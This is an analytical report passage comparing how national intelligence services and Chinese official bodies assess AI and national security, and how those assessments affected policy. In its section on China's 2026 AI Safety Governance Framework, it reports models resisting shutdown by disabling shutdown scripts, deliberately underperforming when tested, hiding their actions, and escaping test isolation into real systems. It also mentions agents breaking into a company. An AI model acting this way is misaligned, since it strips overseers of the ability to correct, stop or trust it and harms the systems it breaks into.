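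The reports serve different purposes. The web page for the Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus* (2026) describes it as one of three Norwegian assessments, with a "threat-oriented" mandate. The National Security Authority writes about weaknesses in Norway's own systems. Denmark divides the work among four assessments, and a separate agency sets the level of the cyber threat. The Dutch domestic service, the AIVD, reviews the past year in an annual report and writes a joint assessment of hostile states with the defence intelligence service (MIVD) and the national counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV).

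### A race seen from the side

In the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Risk Assessment 2019*, the director, Lars Findsen, wrote about a race in quantum computing, robotics and facial recognition that he thought might become part of "a future geopolitical struggle". He also mentioned states that use such technologies indiscriminately. This remark best fits facial recognition, an AI technology that governments can use to follow their own citizens through the streets.

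The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) said that the United States and China were competing to lead in fields with probable military uses, "such as artificial intelligence". Like the American agencies, the report treated Chinese progress as a danger in itself, because that progress would bring military advantages and challenge Western economic strengths. Denmark is not competing for the lead, and its more immediate worry is that China will take Danish knowledge to get ahead.

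According to the agency, Communist Party bodies, universities and companies in China decide which technologies the country needs. They then call on people abroad, including investors, hackers, intelligence officers and associations of Chinese nationals, to look for experts to recruit, companies to buy into and networks to break into. China offers the experts jobs, research agreements or joint ventures, and steals what it cannot obtain that way. The agency called this the greatest threat to Danish research, innovation and technology.

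Much of this is legal, which makes it hard to stop. Chinese law requires many universities to work with the armed forces, and the agency listed AI among the subjects on which Tsinghua University and others cooperate with them. A Danish scientist who writes a paper on image recognition with a colleague at Tsinghua could therefore help improve a Chinese weapon without either of them intending it.

The evidence about AI in particular is thin, though. The two espionage cases the agency described in most detail were a hack of the Czech foreign ministry and a Chinese agent who worked for a member of the European Parliament. Neither was about AI. The agency also gave quantum technology its own section and diagram, but mentioned AI only in scattered sentences.

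The Dutch intelligence service AIVD also warns about Chinese knowledge theft. *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news magazine Cursor, quotes the service's view that the threat has "broadened and deepened". The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) includes a North Korean list of items to acquire, with AI alongside submarine paint, seeds and electric tractors.

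### Questions for a Chinese chatbot

The Estonian service devoted four pages to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that spread around the world in January 2025. It objected that every question a user asks helps to train Chinese AI, and so helps China build AI into its cities, vehicles, ports and power grids. It also criticised DeepSeek's answers, comparing them with those of Western chatbots or with DeepSeek's own answers in another language.

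| Subject of the question | DeepSeek's answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese ambassador's claim in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law | Usually declined to answer | Western chatbots summarised the interview and the Baltic reaction |
| Whether Estonia's foreign ministry has ever criticised China | A statement about mutually beneficial relations | Western chatbots gave recent examples |
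| Estonia's withdrawal from a Chinese-led group of European countries | No explanation in Chinese | DeepSeek explained the reasons in English |
| Whether Russia committed crimes in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians | Declined to answer | None given |

DeepSeek's answers were fairly neutral on older events, such as Estonia's recovery of independence in 1991, but became more evasive as the questions approached the present. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, about 80 per cent of the answer consisted of China's official positions. In an answer about the Donbas region, DeepSeek used "we" as if it were the Chinese government, which the service took as proof that it was copying official statements.

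Intelligence agencies rarely publish evidence that readers can check, so it is a strength that anyone with a browser can repeat these questions. But the service did not state how many times it asked each question, which version of DeepSeek it used or which Western chatbots it chose. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, and one of the replies the service received about the ambassador did not match the others.

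DeepSeek's answers are not enough to support the Estonian service's conclusion that Beijing aims to plant a distorted view of the world in the West. Chinese companies have to satisfy censors at home, so foreigners may be getting answers designed for Chinese users. DeepSeek's use of "we" is also weak evidence, because a model trained on thousands of official statements could imitate their style without being told to. Estonian readers would receive the same distorted answers whether or not China is running a campaign against them. The service presented no evidence of how many Estonians use DeepSeek or believe it.

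The complaint about training is also too broad, because people can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers without sending anything to China. The downloaded models may still have some of the censorship.

This still portrays AI as a tool, but an unusual one. In the American and British assessments, propagandists use AI to make fakes and then have to get them to their victims. With DeepSeek, victims go to the chatbot themselves and ask it questions. Deepfake detection software does not help here, because the main problem is what the chatbot leaves out of its answers.

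### Russia's fakes and drones

The reports pay less attention to Russia's use of AI than to its sabotage, hackers and troops. Estonia's government is the most explicit about it. *Hostile special services*, from the Government Office of Estonia, says that Russian influence operations moved to social media after Estonia restricted Kremlin-controlled channels, and that officials increasingly see deepfakes there. A letter from the Estonian parliament, *ELAK kiri Euroopa parlamentide Euroopa Liidu asjade komisjonidele*, passes on the internal security service's judgement that AI and other digital technologies make Russia's activities easier to scale and harder to detect.

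The Danish service's theme section on hybrid attacks, meaning hostile acts short of war, does not mention AI. It describes a likely Russian operation in early 2025 that used a false statement attributed to a Danish member of parliament to damage relations with the United States over Greenland. According to the service, the hackers who burst pipes at a Danish water company in December 2024 did not need much skill either. The section may leave out AI because Russia can do considerable harm with older methods, such as false quotations, that do not require it.

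Estonia's foreign intelligence service made a stronger claim about effects, writing that AI-generated fake news "has influenced election campaigns in Moldova and Ireland" by causing panic over invented events. It gave no evidence that votes changed. In the same report, it cited open-source information suggesting that Russia had spent around 150 million dollars on its unsuccessful campaign in the Moldovan election. The director general, Kaupo Rosin, also warned readers not to "conjure threats where none exist", since some apparent Russian plots are coincidences, and the same caution applies to suspected fakes.

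All three northern services wrote at length about drones in Ukraine. The Danish service estimated that Russia would make at least 2 million short-range drones in 2025, up from at least 50,000 in 2023. In the preface to the Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026), Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes wrote that drones had "fundamentally altered the battlefield". Drones do not necessarily use AI, since a pilot can steer them by radio. The Danish service mentioned AI in drone warfare only as something that "could" matter in a conflict with China. The American agencies were less cautious, writing in March 2025 that Russia was already using AI in Ukraine.

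Cooperation between Russia and China may matter more than either country's technology, because Russia can offer the wartime experience China lacks, while China has the industrial capacity Russia needs. The Danish service reported that Russia shares its experience of fighting Western equipment with China, and that Chinese companies and Russian universities jointly train people in drone technology. Estonian intelligence added that joint research covers AI and robotics.

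### Depending on foreign suppliers

A country that cannot build its own advanced AI has to get it from an outside supplier, which may then see the country's data, decide what the system will answer, or cut off the service in a dispute. These risks do not fit neatly into the vulnerability framing, because they come from the country's relationship with the supplier and do not require an attacker to break in.

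The Norwegian service makes the broadest version of this argument. It wrote that governments had praised global dependencies since the 1980s and now saw them as weaknesses. It judged that China wants to create more of these dependencies, which together could give it "a decisive advantage in any future conflict", and that Russia sees an opening in European society's dependence on digital services. These passages are about supply chains and digital systems in general, but they also apply to AI. For example, if a hospital relies on a foreign model to read its scans, somebody else can interrupt that service.

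Denmark's intelligence service wrote that several countries, including China, give their security services access to or control over digital products, such as routers and equipment for energy and telecommunications networks. A state that knows of a flaw in such a product can use it to spy or to shut systems down. The service also worried about dependence on Taiwan, which makes the advanced chips that AI data centres need. It judged that a war there that drew in the United States would be "highly likely" to cause a global economic crisis.

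The United States supplies most of the AI that Europeans use. The Danish service wrote that the United States was using its economic and technological strength as an instrument of power, "also against allies and partners", which is a striking statement from a NATO member. It would justify a warning about American AI, but the service did not draw that conclusion, and its main example of a risky supplier was China.

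Estonia's reporting is similarly uneven. Its intelligence service illustrated data leaks with the case of Samsung employees who typed trade secrets into a chatbot in 2023, but did not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT, an American product. It also judged DeepSeek by comparing it with Western chatbots. There are good reasons to trust an ally more than China, but secrets can also leak through an ally's products, and the service's advice on AI tools applies to any supplier. It recommended restricting access, logging and monitoring what the models produce, and removing classified information from training data.

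NCTV's *Evolving world order reaffirms importance of a resilient Netherlands* (2025), a summary of that year's joint assessment, offers at least a partial answer to dependence, concluding that Europe must fend for itself more. In a report on national security, Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, similarly argues that responses to AI often require action by the European Union as well as the Netherlands. This is realistic, since a country of 18 million people has little power on its own over an American or Chinese AI company.

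### When nobody is attacking

The Estonian report's second chapter on AI is for organisations that handle sensitive information. It lists five risks: data leaks, faulty training, cyberattacks, misinformation and manipulation. Only faulty training is mainly about the AI's own behaviour. A model trained on biased or inaccurate data repeats the errors, and chatbots may invent answers because designers often build them to respond positively instead of indicating that they lack an answer.

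The service cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after it began producing racist and sexist messages within a day. Hostile users had provoked it, so the case partly fits the vulnerability framing. The service recommended varied training data, testing before release and "continuous human oversight" of high-risk systems.

The chapter covers autonomous risk only in its mild form, as an unreliable product that people can switch off, and does not discuss systems that resist correction. Its examples were also old by February 2026. To explain manipulation, the service used the Cambridge Analytica voter-profiling scandal, which dates from 2018. The chapter does not mention AI agents, which were about to cause the year's most serious incidents.

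The fullest Dutch coverage of AI is outside the yearly reports. In February 2023 the AIVD published advice on developing AI systems securely, which treats the systems as something to protect. In December 2024 the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV published a much broader joint analysis, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), which compares AI's effect on society with that of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The justice minister sent it to parliament on behalf of three ministries (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024).

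The services organised it around six national security interests, such as the safety of Dutch territory and the economy, rather than around hostile actors. An annex lists criteria for judging the impact on each interest, which brings the method closer to that of a risk register. Like a register, this structure can include accidents, such as a flood barrier that stays open because AI misjudged a storm.

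Even so, the services mainly concluded that AI "very likely" strengthens existing threats, according to *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, an article on the Dutch trade site Security Management. The article adds that AI affects national security in intended and unintended ways. RAND's researchers had reached much the same conclusion about existing threats two months earlier. The conclusion is sound, but it is hard to imagine evidence against it, and it gives ministers no indication of which threat will grow most.

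### Living near Russia

Estonia and Norway border Russia, and Russian warships pass through Danish waters. In February 2026 the Estonian service judged that Russia did not intend to attack any NATO country in the coming year. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the threat from Russia*, of 24 September 2026, is more pessimistic and describes a low but growing risk of a limited attack on NATO countries that border Russia. Ten days earlier, a Russian frigate had fired flares at a Danish military helicopter.

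An agency with such a neighbour has an obvious reason to write about naval threats before AI. Intelligence staff have limited time, and time spent on an AI system that might one day escape control is unavailable for saboteurs who are already at work. This would help to explain why these reports usually mention AI in connection with a hostile state.

Estonia's proximity to Russia may also have influenced the questions the Estonians put to DeepSeek, which covered Bucha, the Donbas and the status of former Soviet republics. Vague answers on these subjects matter more in Estonia than in Portugal because they can leave Estonia's own independence open to question. Although DeepSeek is Chinese, the test largely reflects fear of Russia.

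Distance from Russia is only part of the explanation. The Netherlands is much farther away, and its services wrote a whole analysis of AI, yet Russia and China still dominate their yearly reports. In April 2026 the AIVD's director, Simone Smit, called the threat level the worst in the service's 80 years, and Reuters' *Dutch are facing biggest security threat in decades, intelligence agency says* (2026) lists those two countries as the chief causes. A service's duties also matter. The Estonian service, for example, wrote about unreliable AI in a chapter on protecting classified information, aimed at officials deciding whether to type something into a chatbot.

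## China's official accounts of AI and national security

European and American agencies describe Chinese AI as a danger. Chinese officials also publish warnings about AI. Some concern American AI, while others concern criminals, unrest at home, or machines that people can no longer control.

China has no yearly threat assessment. The closest equivalent is a technical guide to AI safety that a standards committee has issued every September since 2024. The first edition covered loss of control, eighteen months before the American agencies wrote about keeping humans in control.

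### Which documents count

China has never published its national security strategy, according to *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era* from the European Values Center, a Czech think tank. It does publish white papers, which explain government policy to readers at home and abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* counts 173 since 1991, but the May 2025 white paper was the first specifically about national security. Readers therefore have to piece together the official view of AI from documents that differ greatly in authority.

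The 2017 AI development plan is the highest-ranking document. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it and made the science ministry responsible for carrying it out. The white paper also states the government's position, but it explains policy and contains no orders.

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards, produces a yearly guide, the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, said in an interview that companies have no legal duty to follow the framework, but that regulators can judge them against it. The interview appears in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada.

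Essays are harder to rank by authority than government decisions. Officials read Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, to learn how the Party thinks about a subject, but an essay there is not a government decision. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so his published essay on AI is the nearest Chinese counterpart to a speech by the head of MI5.

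### 2017: a race, and a tool for stability

The State Council released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, two months after Dan Coats told the US Senate about adversaries' use of AI. It is mainly a plan for growth. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goals were for China to build a "first-mover advantage" and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2026, the American agencies used "first-mover advantage" to describe something the United States already had.

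The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote that China's security situation had become more complex. It also acknowledged that China was behind, lacking major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

A short passage on risk in the State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan lists changes to employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law and international relations. It says these could affect "economic security, and social stability", so the government must keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan also orders research on AI's influence on national security and the creation of an early-warning system. It tells officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The American threat assessments of 2016 and 2017 had also listed unemployment as a risk.

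The plan also presents AI as a means of keeping order. The State Council wanted officials to use it to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which it thought would help maintain stability. Software that detects anger spreading in a city lets the authorities act before people gather. A Western reader might well consider this a danger of AI, as the American agencies did when they wrote about Chinese mass surveillance.

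The State Council came close to mentioning loss of control when it said it wanted countries to study common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". In Marxist writing, alienation means that something people have made comes to dominate them as an alien power, so "robot alienation" may refer to machines that turn against their makers. The State Council did not explain the phrase there, and the mention is too brief to count as a warning.

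### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the framework could cover a chatbot's mistakes, a hacker's attack and an AI system that escapes supervision without specifying which of them the security service should handle. It sorts risks by origin: defects in the technology, harm from how people apply it, and wider effects on society.

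The first edition, published in September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described this as China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. "Cannot be ruled out" is a weak claim, since it fits any chance above zero, but the edition described what AI would do, which the British government's entry on AI in July 2025 avoided.

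The second edition, published in September 2025, warned more sharply that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. Such a leap would deprive regulators of the warning they would get from gradual change. The edition also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website described as a guard against threats to human survival.

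TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, moves from speculation to actual incidents. A box on unexpected behaviour, based on industry reports, describes models that kept running after an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. In the last example, models trying to raise their test scores escaped isolation and broke into real systems outside. This matches the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, although the committee named no company.

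In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend because models learn and improve themselves. The committee called for "attention and vigilance" about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

The same document also uses the other framings. Its passages on misuse describe how attackers can launch complex cyber attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, which is the tool framing that the British and Canadian cyber agencies use. It also describes how attackers can corrupt training data or plant hidden instructions, which is the vulnerability framing.

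On supply chains, the committee wrote that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It was clearly referring to American controls. This fear resembles the Norwegian and Danish worry about foreign suppliers, except that China's supplier has already stopped selling it some of the goods. Neither concern fits any of the five framings well.

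### Security of the Party

The May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, helps explain what "security" means in these texts. The government's "holistic" idea of national security extends to AI, biosecurity and public health (The Diplomat, 2025). The people's security is the final aim, but political security is "the fundamental task", which means protecting the Party's absolute leadership and the socialist system.

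In the white paper's preface, the Chinese government (2025) also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". The objection is to other countries' restrictions on trade and technology, and it resembles scholars' criticism of securitisation. It fits poorly with a definition of security wide enough to include public health.

China's national emergency plan also mentions AI, though a mention falls far short of a scenario that hospitals or power companies can rehearse. Britain has so far left AI out of its scored list of emergencies.

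Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 links AI to political security. Reuters reported his warning that the strongest American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, as a defensive tool. China's power grid was probably not among them, so to Chen the model would look like a weapon held by others.

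The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reported a different part of the essay, a warning that AI could immediately threaten the Party's grip on power and the country's stability. The two accounts are compatible, because a foreign hacker who stops the trains and a fake video of a collapsing bank could both bring angry crowds into the street, and a security ministry would treat either as a political event. The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than that AI will help people "tear society apart first".

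Chen's account mostly treats AI as a tool that can be used to threaten the Communist Party's rule. American assessments also discuss fakes that stir up quarrels, but they describe damage to elections and public trust.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published the essay "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance" (青原 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*) under the name Qing Yuan. In its most quoted sentence, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models "already show signs of breaking away from human constraints". Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks "threatening human survival".

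Qing Yuan's warning about escape comes near the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated AI attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and military algorithms whose misjudgements could quickly escalate a conflict. The worry about military algorithms closely resembles the "battlefield surprise" in the 2019 American assessment. Qing Yuan introduced the warning about escape as "more alarming" than the rest, but gave it one sentence and no example.

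*Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. His judgement is about the outlet as much as the words. Two years earlier, the regulator's framework had already described AI competing with humans for control, but a standards committee writes for engineers and companies, while Qiushi writes for the Party.

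The post also gives reasons to interpret the essay cautiously. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" loosely, as a burst of intelligence that need not involve machines rapidly improving themselves. Some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan also did not call for AI development to slow down.

On 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, reprinted the first part of the essay, including the warning, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The editors left out the later parts, including the attack on export controls, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the warning. The reprint doesn't show that anyone above the editors chose to include it.

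### Beside the American wording

| Text | What might happen | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese framework, 2024 | AI gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | Cannot be ruled out |
| Chinese framework, 2025 | The same kind of escape, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Possible |
| US assessment, March 2026 | People fail to "maintain control of the machines" | No probability; control is "essential" |
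| Chinese framework, September 2026 | AI's progress outruns human foresight and control | Self-acceleration already visible; the outcome is open |
| Qiushi, November 2026 | AI forms its own goals and threatens human survival | Signs of escape already visible; the rest possible |

The Chinese texts are generally more specific than the American one. TC260 listed loss-of-control behaviours that an engineer could test for, such as interfering with a shutdown, while ODNI's analysts did not describe what a loss of control would look like. The American passage is more specific only about the US government's own use of AI in war and intelligence. Qing Yuan discussed autonomous weapons as a problem for the world without mentioning China's own.

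None of the five warnings gives a probability. Chinese and American readers can learn from them that their own governments take the danger seriously enough to write it down, but not whether the other government thinks the chance is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

The comparison also involves different kinds of author. The American sentence comes from intelligence agencies, while the Chinese language about AI escaping human control comes from a regulator, a Party journal and the president. The Chinese intelligence minister's essay was reportedly about foreign models and domestic stability. The two countries' intelligence agencies may therefore be more alike than the table suggests, since both write mainly about what a rival could do with AI.

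### Sincere concern or diplomacy

Outsiders disagree about why Chinese officials write this way. Some think the officials are worried, while others think they talk about losing control of AI because it helps China look responsible, blame the United States and resist American restrictions.

The length of the record supports the first reading. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements going back to 2017. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". But MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to agree on limits to AI, has a reason to look for encouraging signs, and most of its examples are speeches to international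 audiences, where a government would say such things for effect.

Domestic rules are better evidence because they impose burdens on Chinese companies. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In its 2026 framework, TC260 also acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open models, which anyone can download, and that developers cannot repair every copy. This admission reflects poorly on China, because Chinese companies are the leading publishers of such models and promote them abroad.

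The timing and audience of China's official warnings about AI are the first evidence that they serve a diplomatic purpose. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the 2026 framework also appeared in English, "clearly aimed for Western audiences". That month Beijing dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. It is hard to reconcile dismissing American laboratories' warnings with Qiushi's own warnings about the same danger.

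A commentary on Qiushi's website that July is the clearest case of using the danger to criticise the United States. 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame for a possible loss of control over AI?"), retold the OpenAI break-in at length, reported the view that loss of control was now a "real" risk, and presented the break-in as proof that America's market-led approach could send AI out of control. A month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got round the limits of a test environment, which suggests that the cause is not specific to American policy.

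Qing Yuan similarly argues that if no country can handle these dangers alone, cutting China off from technology and meeting in small Western clubs makes everyone less safe. Qing accuses "individual countries" of doing both, and of over-securitising AI, and proposes working through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cooperation would start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, rather than with the danger of models escaping human constraints.

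These points show that officials use the danger to their advantage, but they could do so and still believe it is real. Publishing in English proves little, since a country that wanted others to adopt common safeguards would also need to do that. Refusing to slow down is also weak evidence of insincerity, because a country that thinks it is behind may fear AI and still expect a pause to preserve its rival's lead. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, went further, wondering whether Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that Americans were debating.

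A third possibility is that the concern is sincere but about something different. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. "Under human control" can then mean more to the Party than to an American engineer. An AI agent that faithfully helps its user organise a protest is under human control by the engineer's definition but out of control by the Party's. A model that disables its own shutdown script would be out of control by both definitions, so the two governments could agree on that case while disagreeing about the purpose of control.

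The most persuasive explanation is probably that the regulators are worried and the propagandists find the worry useful. The technical framework, with its unnamed companies and criticism of open models, reads like an attempt to solve a problem. The Qiushi pieces read more like arguments about who should set the world's AI rules.

China's handling of its own AI accidents may provide better evidence. After Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's account of the leaders' second meeting that month gave little detail. Thorbecke is sceptical of such arrangements because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon dispute of 2023. A government interested only in appearances would have little reason to tell Washington that a Chinese model had escaped, since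 the news would be embarrassing and would help critics of Chinese AI.

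## What the assessments changed in policy

Officials in Washington, London and Beijing have all published warnings about people losing control of AI, but it is hard to show that any of these warnings changed government policy. In the cases below, officials mostly cited assessments to support existing plans, or wrote them after policy had changed. The biggest policy change on autonomous AI came in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into a real company's systems.

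### Cause, justification or record

An assessment can relate to a policy in at least three ways, and each leaves different traces.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment caused the policy | Officials had no such plan before, and a law, budget or speech credits the assessment | The plan is older than the assessment |
| It gave an existing policy its justification | Officials cite it when defending something they already wanted | Nobody mentions it in the debate |
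| It followed policy or events | It describes measures or incidents that are already public | It raised the subject before anyone else |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Ministers will cite whatever supports their plans, so a citation shows that an assessment was useful to them more than that it influenced them. Dates can also mislead, because ministers read classified assessments that may be months ahead of the public ones. Policy can also shape the assessments, as when the president's National Security Strategy set the order of topics in the 2026 American report.

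### Chips for China

The strongest case for the competition framing's influence on policy is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Congress took an early step in August 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Dan Coats's assessment from six months earlier is an unlikely cause, because its passage on AI named no rival. His 2017 assessment, which attributed a list of dangers to adversaries' use of AI, is a more likely cause.

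In its *Final Report* of March 2021, the commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment that would keep China at least two generations behind. A month later, the intelligence agencies released their first public assessment in two years. It called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness but did not mention AI in its chapter on China.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is good evidence that the commission influenced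 policy, since the restrictions resembled its proposals and some of the same people were involved. But the commission was an advisory body that proposed policies, which intelligence analysts are not supposed to do.

The agencies' own influence is harder to find, because export controls have not changed in step with their reports. The March 2025 edition described Chinese theft and sanctions evasion in severe terms. In April the Commerce Department began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within the earlier limits on sales to China. By August it was granting the licences. No new assessment had come out in between, though there had been trade talks and Nvidia had lobbied heavily.

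The agencies wrote more mildly about Chinese AI in March 2026, but the government tightened the controls that November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The government had earlier relaxed a restriction after a harsh edition. The public assessments do not explain the November decision, though a classified report on Chinese use of foreign data centres might.

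The effect of policy on the assessments is easier to see than the reverse. By 2025, for example, the agencies were reporting that export controls made it hard for China to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

### Deepfakes

The agencies' warning about deepfakes may have influenced policy. In January 2019 they forecast that rivals would probably use deepfakes against the United States. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on the subject that June, and Congress passed legislation on it in December.

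But members of Congress had raised the issue first. In September 2018 Adam Schiff and two other representatives, one of them a Republican, wrote to Coats to ask for a report on deepfakes. The forecast appeared four months later and may have been partly a response to their letter.

A more immediate reason for the June hearing was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that had spread on social media a few weeks earlier. Someone had used ordinary editing software to slow it down so that she seemed to slur her words. The committee's witnesses were outside experts rather than intelligence officials.

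In the December law, part of the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign use of deepfakes and authorised a prize for tools that detect them. Legislators had asked for an assessment before they received the January forecast, which probably helped them justify their interest but did not create it. They then held a hearing and ordered another assessment, so the main result was more reporting.

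### Britain's summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, before Britain published its National Risk Register on 3 August, so the register did not prompt the summit. The register's short box on AI listed the summit among the government's plans, and it took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

A better example of influence came in late October, when the government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (2023). In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said the government had taken the unusual step of publishing its analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Public evidence that a leader used an assessment to justify a new body rarely gets clearer than this.

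It is weaker evidence that the assessment caused the policy, because the institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the government had set up months earlier. The assessment was also less alarming than the policy. It forecast that by 2025 generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones, while Sunak spoke of an unlikely but extreme case in which humanity loses control of AI completely.

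At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and unintended problems of control. Britain's *Chronic risks analysis*, published almost two years later in July 2025, still left out loss of control.

### "Model autonomy" in a defence bill

In June 2026, three months after the American agencies wrote that people must keep control of machines, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, filed an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill that raised similar concerns. It refers to "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", which mean, roughly, an AI system's ability to act by itself and to mislead people on purpose.

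*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed changing Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defence act, which covers the Pentagon's work on AI. The Pentagon's AI office would define levels of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts in many fields. The definitions would emphasise the capabilities that matter most for security, including biological weapons, hacking, autonomy and deception, and would "inform intelligence collection requirements", as well as purchasing and national strategy. The amendment would not order intelligence agencies to look for these capabilities. Intelligence officers might look for signs of deception in a foreign model, but only if somebody turned the definitions into instructions.

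The amendment is much more specific about China. A new group of analysts would write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI at least once a year and keep a classified database of Chinese programmes and the people who run them. The amendment does not require similar assessments of American systems. Its closest provisions call for crisis exercises and response plans, which could cover an American system that escapes control, and for teaching generals and admirals about AI safety and control.

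Harrigan probably did not take his list of capabilities from the intelligence agencies, whose March passage on human control contained nothing like it. He wanted the Pentagon to review AI developers' safety frameworks, which companies have long organised around similar capabilities.

The House Rules Committee made the amendment eligible for a vote as number 153. The House adopted it by voice vote in a package of 54, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments and their outcomes. Other items in the package dealt with dietary supplements, recycled minerals and treatment for babies with misshapen heads. The official one-sentence description mentions "tracking PRC AI capabilities" (the PRC is China) and countering adversaries' AI, but not autonomy or deception, which the text also covers.

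The House passed the whole bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The House text and the Senate committee's version were still separate bills in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) described what each chamber wanted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House had therefore approved the amendment, but it was not law.

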